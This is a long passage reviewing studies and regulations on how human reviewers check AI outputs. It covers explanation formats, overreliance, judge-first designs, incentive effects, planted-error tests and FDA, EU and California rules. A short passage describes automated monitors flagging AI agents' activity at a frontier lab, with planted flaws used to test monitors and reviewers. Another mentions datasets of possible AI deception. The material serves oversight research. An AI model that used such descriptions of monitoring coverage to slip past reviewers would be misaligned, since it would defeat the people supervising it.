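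In a study of 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In another study, 76 people could give up part of their pay to see the AI's path through a maze. They gave up more when the maze was harder, and more for a drawn path than for a written one.

One version of the display turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. This result is less useful than it looks, because software that can detect where a path crosses a wall could reject the answer itself. The ordinary drawn path also made every one of the AI's errors visible, which rationales do not. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos says that developers have few explanation techniques that take much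 less work to check than the task itself.

### Visual puzzles and verbal logic

If an explanation's usefulness depends on how easily people can check it, the same kind of explanation should help on some tasks and fail on others. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this difference between visual puzzles and verbal logic in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. The participants were university students in groups of 20, and each answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six.

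In the visual puzzles, 100 students had to choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Those who saw a written rationale corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, meaning they rejected its answer and found the right one. Those who saw the probability the AI assigned to each option corrected 37.5%. Across the four groups that had AI help, the differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). The two figures are also hard to compare because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the rationales while a specialised puzzle-solving model supplied the probabilities.

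The verbal questions came from a law-school admission test, and 80 other students answered them with help from ChatGPT-5.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | AI errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

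The AI's rationales helped students accept right answers and correct wrong ones, and the students who saw them were the only group to score above the AI's own 60%. The gain in overall accuracy was statistically significant. The gain in corrected errors is less certain because the paper prints the same test result for both measures, and one of the two results is probably a copying mistake. If every judgement were independent, the 20-point gain over showing the answer alone would have a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 35 points, but the true interval is probably wider.

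The contrast could arise because some explanations are easier to check than others. A student can compare a sentence about an argument with the argument, but has to turn a sentence about shapes back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest a mismatch between words and pictures. They also note that the two studies used different models and that the quality of the rationales may have differed, so the design cannot isolate a cause.

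The result is awkward for Fok and Weld, who had classed written arguments about law-school questions as not checkable. They could reclassify these arguments as checkable, but if a rationale counts as checkable whenever it turns out to help, no result could refute the thesis. A fair test would first measure how long some people take to check the rationales and how long others take to answer the questions unaided, and then use those times to predict which rationales will help.

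### Evidence or argument

An AI can support an answer by quoting a document or by arguing from it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two. They asked 162 people to check 15 details, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had drawn from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer by keyword, and the third saw a language model's explanation. The catch rates, false-alarm rates and d′ values below are calculated from the published averages.

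| Shown | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% | 2.0 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% | 1.9 |
| AI's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 41% | 2% | 1.8 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who saw explanations caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups. They seem to have distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the others, but to have been much more willing to accept answers. The retrieved paragraphs cut the time by more than a quarter without a similar shift toward acceptance.

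The explanations had little chance to do better. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify whatever answer it received, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer, which gave participants a good reason to accept any answer that AI appeared to approve. Participants also couldn't open the article, so they had nothing to check the explanation against.

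In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and links to web sources on 308 people. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions, and the AI was right on half of them. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers tended to look more plausible than its right ones. This is why two of the d′ values, calculated from the published rates, are negative.

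| Shown with the AI's answer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Links to sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

Links alone raised the catch rate and lowered the false-alarm rate. Explanations lowered both rates, and adding an explanation to the links removed most of the gain in catches. The links helped even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. People who opened a link for a wrong answer still gave that answer 63% of the time. When a link goes to a whole web page, the reader has to find the relevant line, and participants spent about twice as long on questions where they clicked a link.

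Explanations did sometimes reveal an error. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People caught 30.3% of the errors with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. A contradiction is easy to check for because the reader needs only the text, yet about 70% of people still accepted the answer. Kim and colleagues add that contradictions may have little effect where noticing them takes specialist knowledge.

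### Helping fact-checkers at Google DeepMind

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google's AI laboratory varied how much of an AI's work fact-checkers could see. The fact-checkers were online workers who judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only about 60% on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. The main comparison used those 280 sentences and ten groups of about 72 people.

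Unaided workers were right 69.3% of the time. Workers who saw the AI's search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages, but not its verdict, were right 73.3% of the time (p = .023). The quotations helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, so their overall gain was not significant.

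The benefit of quotations is less certain than it looks from the headline figures. Quotations were the only one of nine kinds of assistance that produced a significant improvement. A follow-up found a larger gain, but it compared an earlier unaided group with workers who had often had practice. In a third round, with more practised workers, quotations made no significant difference, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together significantly lowered accuracy. The finding that verdicts with arguments mislead people has therefore held up better than the finding that quotations help.

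*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares one author with this work, Rishub Jain, gives similar evidence. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions and possible cases of AI deception. On items that the model got wrong, the majority answer of three unaided people was right 36.7% of the time. When people saw up to three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale, this fell to 20.6%. The researchers did not assign people to conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

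### Reasons that leave something out

An answer can be wrong even when every reason in its rationale passes a check, because the rationale can omit something. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits and ask which is nearest. A valid path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. They predict that drawing the shortest path to all three would solve the problem, but a drawn path proves only that a route of that length exists. A reviewer would still have to trust that the AI had not missed a shorter one.

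The same gap makes a refusal harder to check than an award. An award can rest on a single line, such as the date in the doctor's note, but a refusal rests on the claim that no such line exists anywhere in a sixty-page file. No quotation can establish that, so to check it fully she would have to read the whole file, which is the work the AI was supposed to save her.

The benefits office could have software list every passage that mentions a date or a length of time. The officer could then read twenty lines instead of sixty pages, much as a list of assumptions lets the reviewer of an agent's work skip most of its steps. But she would miss any passage that implies a long illness without giving a date. Excerpts generally carry this risk. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which people worked faster from excerpts than from full documents but missed more of the key information.

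### True evidence that points one way

A rationale can also mislead if the evidence in it is selective. Suppose a claimant's file contains ten passages about how well she copes, and eight of them favour refusal if refusal is right, but only four if it is wrong. A model that looks for three passages that favour refusal can find them in either case, so the officer learns nothing about the claim by confirming that all three are genuine.

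Three passages drawn at random would tell her much more. The chance that all three favour refusal is

(8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8) = 47% if refusal is right, and

(4 × 3 × 2) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8) = 3% if it is wrong.

Both displays could contain the same quotations, but the quotations are informative only if nobody chose them to fit the verdict. A display of evidence should therefore state how the system selected it. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the paragraphs were not fully neutral because the search query included the AI's answer, but keyword matching can still return a paragraph that contradicts the answer.

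Showing arguments for other answers, as two-sided explanations do, is a less dependable remedy. Jain and colleagues gave one group two complete AI analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Seeing both didn't help people when the AI was right, and it didn't hurt them when the AI was wrong. In two of the datasets Shi and colleagues used, when the model's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% and 16% of the answers people picked from the list were correct.

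### Reviewers who cannot judge the reason

To verify a path through a maze, a person must know that paths may not cross walls. Fok and Weld accept that verification requires such knowledge of the task, but their mazes required almost none. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied a different kind of hard decision. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five, with a suggestion from an AI. About half also saw the words that had most influenced the AI.

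The researchers measured a decision's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it when they worked unaided. When the decision was easy, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions if words were highlighted. This benefit disappeared as decisions became harder, and for the hardest ones the highlighting may have led people to accept more wrong suggestions.

This looks like the reverse of the maze result, where explanations helped only in the hardest mazes, because the two tasks are hard in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of work, but anyone who traces the path can be certain of the result. An ambiguous biography is no longer or harder to read than a clear one, and the highlighted words don't show which of two plausible professions is right. Zhang and colleagues argue that many real decisions resemble the biographies, and give the example of medical images, which are no more complex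 when the diagnosis is less clear.

Whether a reason is easier to check than the answer therefore depends partly on who is checking. Once fact-checkers had practised, quotations that had helped them earlier no longer helped significantly, perhaps because they had become good at finding evidence themselves. In the benefits office, an experienced officer and a new one can both confirm that the doctor's note gives March 2025. If the rationale argues that a normal scan rules out severe symptoms, both can confirm that the scan was normal, but perhaps neither knows whether people with this rare condition usually have normal scans.

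## How much a reviewer needs to know to challenge an output

If the misread date caused the wrongful refusal, the officer needs only one line of the doctor's note to challenge it. She can ignore how the model works, how the office tested it and what else it received. But she doesn't know beforehand that the date is the problem, so to have a fair chance of catching any of the four errors, she needs far more information than she will use on most claims. Lawmakers who want to guarantee real review have to decide how much of that information officers must receive.

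### What a clinician must be able to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has set the most detailed threshold. The agency can regulate software that advises clinicians as a medical device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that meets four criteria. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) interprets these criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, must work with medical information such as a patient's diagnosis or published studies, and must support a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must also enable the clinician to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

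To meet the last criterion, FDA recommends four disclosures:

- *Intended use.* The product's purpose, the clinicians who should use it and the patients it covers.
- *Inputs.* The medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it matters and what quality it must have.
- *Development and validation.* A plain-language account of the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. A clinician should be able to judge whether the data represent her patients, and whether there are groups on which nobody has tested the software.
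- *Knowns and unknowns about this patient.* Relevant facts about the patient, and any problems such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

The first two would mostly belong in a workflow explanation, and the study results in a limits statement. FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the logic applied to the patient, such as which practice guideline criteria the patient met. It asks for this background no matter how complex the software is, even if the method is a trade secret. It also warns against information overload and advises putting the facts most important to the decision first.

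FDA's examples show how demanding the threshold is. One hypothetical product suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Its labelling describes the purpose, users, patients and outputs, and clinicians have time to study it. The product still falls short of the threshold because clinicians can't see what information it takes from the patient's record, how closely the training cases resemble their own patients, or which variables mattered most. Another product ranks treatments for depression and identifies its inputs clearly, but it falls short because clinicians can't read the full studies it relies on or see which of them best match the patient.

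If the benefits office had to meet this standard, the officer would learn that nobody had tested the system on people with the claimant's condition, but she might still not learn about the consultant's letter. In the FDA's example of acceptable software for kidney disease, the output shows whether any expected information was missing from the record. Software can do that when it has a fixed list of required facts. A disability file has no fixed contents, so the software would have no blank field to flag when the letter arrived late.

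Disclosure can't make up for a lack of time. FDA does not accept that a clinician can independently review advice meant for an urgent decision. For example, it would not enforce device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it would if the software predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that FDA used to treat urgency under the third criterion and now treats it under the fourth, as an obstacle to review. According to Covington, the agency still hasn't made clear when a decision counts as time-critical, which leaves it uncertain whether the same reasoning would apply to an officer with fifteen minutes to review a sixty-page file.

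FDA doesn't specify what share of wrong recommendations clinicians must catch. Under its nonbinding guidance, developers may need to test usability "in some cases". Software that meets all four criteria avoids device regulation, which can include FDA approval before sale. Its maker therefore has a strong reason to regard clinicians' review as adequate, and doesn't have to show that clinicians who receive the disclosures reject more bad advice.

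### Thresholds in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 13, the supplier must provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and help users interpret its output. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. FDA's guidance has no equivalent of Article 26 because it covers software, not hospital staffing.

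Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* turns this into questions for employers, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether the system offers several possible outputs instead of one. An employer could answer yes to both without knowing how many bad recommendations its recruiters accept, and none of the three articles requires anyone to measure that.

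These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding eligibility for benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled on how much must be explained to the person affected by an automated decision, rather than to a reviewer. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that GDPR entitles such a customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested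 it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, a court or regulator must see it and weigh the company's interests against the customer's.

An explanation of that type could reveal the effect of the claimant's postcode if it covered the postcode. But it goes to the person affected, as do explanations under Article 86 and Canada's directive, and usually arrives after the harm.

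California's privacy regulator has written rules for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside the rules, a business needs a human reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Adequate review also avoids regulation under FDA's scheme, but California's test is stricter in one respect, because the reviewer must actually look beyond the output, while FDA requires only that she be able to.

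| Rule | Who gets the explanation | Main content | Must anyone show that reviewers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Clinician | Use, inputs, validation, facts about this patient | No, though some products may need usability tests |
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Organisation and its overseers | Purpose, accuracy, risks, how to interpret and override | No |
| C-203/22 | Person affected | How their data led to the result | No |
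| California's rules | Nobody in particular, but the reviewer must be able to interpret the output | Output and other relevant information | No |

### From informed reviewer to effective review

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that GDPR and the AI Act both rely on human oversight as a safeguard, and asks what has to be true of the human for the safeguard to be real. Anyone who expects disclosure to achieve this is relying on a chain of premises:

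1. The reviewer receives accurate information about the system and the case.
2. She has the time and expertise to use it.
3. By using it, she notices when an output is wrong.
4. When she notices, she rejects the output.
5. Her rejection changes the result.

If all five premises hold, giving reviewers the information makes them effective. The rules above mainly secure the first premise, which can still fail when a stated accuracy figure goes out of date. FDA's exception for urgent decisions implies that the second can fail no matter how good the information is.

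The third premise is weaker than it looks, even for experts. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when the AI gave a wrong recommendation with a simple, easy-to-follow explanation.

Reviewers can also fail to check outputs that they are able to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) recounts a lawsuit in which a filing cited cases that did not exist. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on the cases in an order that an appeal court later set aside. Both had the training and the authority to reject the citations, and looking up a case takes minutes.

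The fourth premise depends on the reviewer's motives. EDPS reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. More information about the AI would not have changed that priority.

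The fifth premise is about authority, which Article 26 and California's rules do address. EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the British exams regulator, which in 2020 used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how it used the algorithm.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

To reduce overreliance, EDPS recommends that auditors examine whether staff should record a judgement before the system reveals its own.

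In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of delaying the AI's advice. Members of the public judged whether the two photographs in each pair showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half the pairs of faces and had to ask to see it for the rest. They asked about a quarter of the time, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. People who asked were more likely to follow the answer, right or wrong, probably because they asked when they were unsure. In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer but sometimes had to ask for a score of how similar the faces were. They followed the AI less when they had asked for the score, and again their accuracy did not improve significantly.

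In the third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs on their own, then saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. For other pairs, they saw the AI's answer from the start. The catch rates and false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published percentages and cover every pair, including those where people never saw the AI's answer because it matched their own.

| When people saw the AI's answer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ |
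|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 72% | 6.0% | 92.3% | 2.1 |
| Only after a different first judgement | 62% | 4.3% | 93.2% | 2.0 |

The difference in overall accuracy was not significant. People who judged first did significantly better when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong. Their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones hardly changed, and they agreed with the AI more.

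A first judgement protects a reviewer only if she is confident enough to keep it. Kokje and colleagues point to the cases where a person made the same mistake as the AI, so nothing prompted a second look. People also gave up judgements that were correct. Their first judgements were right on 74% of the pairs the AI got wrong, slightly better than the 72% they managed with its answer in view, but they abandoned about one in six of those correct judgements after learning that the AI disagreed. Similarly, participants in the heart-sound trial who judged first did worse in the last block than those who saw the AI's answer from the start.

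The AI was wrong on only three pairs in each set of 40, so the catch rates are based on about 258 judgements each. Staff who check identities for a living may also behave differently. For the benefits office, the workload is a bigger obstacle, because an officer who judges every claim first does the whole job herself. The office could ask officers to judge only a small random sample of claims first, which would also show how often they change their minds and whether they are right to.

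### Why rare errors make attention expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school identified another threat to reviewers' motivation, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. The more reliable an AI becomes, the more an organisation must pay to keep people checking it carefully, according to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of the paradox in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

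A simple case of their model shows why. Suppose that a share p of the AI's outputs is wrong. A reviewer chooses a level of effort, e, between 0 and 1, and catches that share of the errors. The effort costs her e²/2 dollars' worth of trouble per output. If her employer pays R dollars for every final answer that is correct, her expected gain per output is

R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2,

which is greatest when e = R × p. To make it worth her while to catch half the errors, R must equal 0.5 ÷ p. That is $5 per correct answer if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and $50 if it is wrong 1% of the time. Her effort costs her the same 12.5 cents in both cases. The price rises because an employer who pays for correct answers pays mostly for the AI's work, and her own effort rarely makes a difference.

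Yin and colleagues show that as errors become rarer, payments proportional to accuracy must grow at least as fast as 1/p. More elaborate schemes can slow this growth, but pay that depends only on accuracy still rises without limit.

Managers might respond by accepting occasional failures, delaying better AI, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The Wharton summary also suggests that it would be cheaper to use AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses, so that people know where to look. That gives organisations an economic reason to provide a good limits statement.

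An older field experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, fits the theory. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés with AI help of varying quality. According to Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Those whose AI was right only 75% of the time stayed more alert and improved with practice.

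Error rates in some real uses are already low enough for this to matter. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries in which 1.47% of cases contained invented material and 3.45% contained omissions. At that rate, a clinician would read an average of 68 cases for each one that contained invented material.

Reviewers also have motives other than pay. A benefits officer may check carefully because she cares about claimants, and few offices pay reviewers for each correct answer. But she has other claims waiting, and it is hard to keep reading carefully out of goodwill when she almost never finds a problem.

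### Planted errors as a test of reviewers

Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. In the simple case above, if 5% of outputs contain a planted error and the bonus is $10, her best level of effort is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, however accurate the AI is. She would again catch half the errors and earn an average bonus of 25 cents per output.

The model assumes that the reviewer never rejects a correct output. A real officer paid only for catching errors could earn more by becoming suspicious of everything. An office that used such a bonus would have to deduct for wrongful rejections.

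Planted errors also directly measure how well people review, which none of the AI rules above requires but other fields do. In the US, everyone who examines cervical smear slides must enrol in a testing programme, according to *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements* from CMS, the agency that oversees clinical laboratories. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires each of them to take a test at least once a year and pass it. Under the same regulations, people who keep failing need further training and a score of at least 90% on a set of 20 slides, and a laboratory that ignores the rules can lose its permission to do this work and the public payments for it. These tests cover people who read slides themselves, but a regulator could apply the same approach to people who review an AI's reading.

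*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines how these companies supervise the AI agents that do their internal research. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and people review about 50. Researchers have planted flaws to test the monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable published test of the human reviewers. They propose reporting the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the reviewers.

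Pistillo and colleagues warn that catch rates from planted errors probably overstate reviewers' performance on real work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Catch rates also depend on how obvious the errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They caught 29% when the planted rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. An office could therefore raise or lower its reported catch rate by planting easier or harder errors.

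The kind of error matters too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people also found missing steps harder to notice than contradictions. The benefits office should therefore test whether officers notice missing documents as well as wrong dates. It could take an old claim, withhold one letter from the model, and see whether officers notice that the letter is not on the list.

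### When a minimum becomes a form to fill in

Critics of fixed disclosure rules argue that any required list becomes paperwork. The supplier fills every box with safe, general text, the officer learns to skip it, and the office keeps the form as proof that review took place. The weak effects of repeated disclaimers support this argument. So does a 2018 study by Stevenson, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, in which judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits.

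The objection is stronger against information that is the same for every case, such as how the developers trained the model, than against information that differs from file to file, such as the list of documents. Officers need to read the first kind once, during their own training, and again when it changes. Dropping the minimum would also leave reviewers with whatever suppliers chose to tell them. The makers of the mammogram software in FDA's hypothetical example could keep hiding its inputs.

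A better minimum would require evidence that each disclosure works, such as the trial suggested earlier in which only one group of officers sees the list of documents. The trial would need about 93 planted errors in each group to reliably detect a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%. That is too many for a small office, but a supplier or ministry could run the trial once for many offices. Someone independent would have to choose the errors, or the trial could become a formality as well.

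### Which errors each explanation can expose

The table applies this standard to the refused claim. The last four rows are checks that need no explanation of the AI.

| What the office uses | Missing input | Out-of-range case | Visible slip | Hidden cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow explanation with a list of documents | Yes, if the file mentions the letter | No | No | Rarely |
| Agent's action trace | Yes, if it records the failed search | No | Helps her find the page | No |
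| Limits statement | Rarely | Yes, if it names the untested condition | Yes, if it warns about dates | Only as a general warning |
| Confidence figure | No | Unreliable | Sometimes | No |
| Rationale or reasoning trace | No | No | Yes, if she checks it against the file | Rarely |
| Quoted passages from the file | No | No | Yes | No |
| Model explanation for one case | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps, but heatmaps helped little |
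| Fresh assessment of the whole file | Yes, if the letter is there | Yes, if the assessor understands the condition | Yes | Corrects the refusal without revealing the cause |
| Rerunning old claims with one detail changed | No | No | No | Yes, as a pattern across claims |
| Audit of decided claims | Yes, if auditors look for missing documents | Yes, given enough similar claims | Yes | Only if auditors compare groups |
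| Planted errors | Show how often officers catch it | Show how often officers catch it | Show how often officers catch it | Little use, since one file gives no sign of it |

Only a fresh assessment could correct the wrongful refusal regardless of which error caused it, but it would take all the time the office hoped to save. The office has time for fresh assessments of only a sample of claims. EDPS cautions that reviewers usually examine such samples after the decisions have taken effect, and that sampling doesn't protect people outside the sample. For most claimants, then, the only check before the refusal letter goes out is the officer's fifteen-minute review. She would use that time best if she had a list of documents to compare with the file, a sentence stating which conditions nobody has tested, and a page number for every date.
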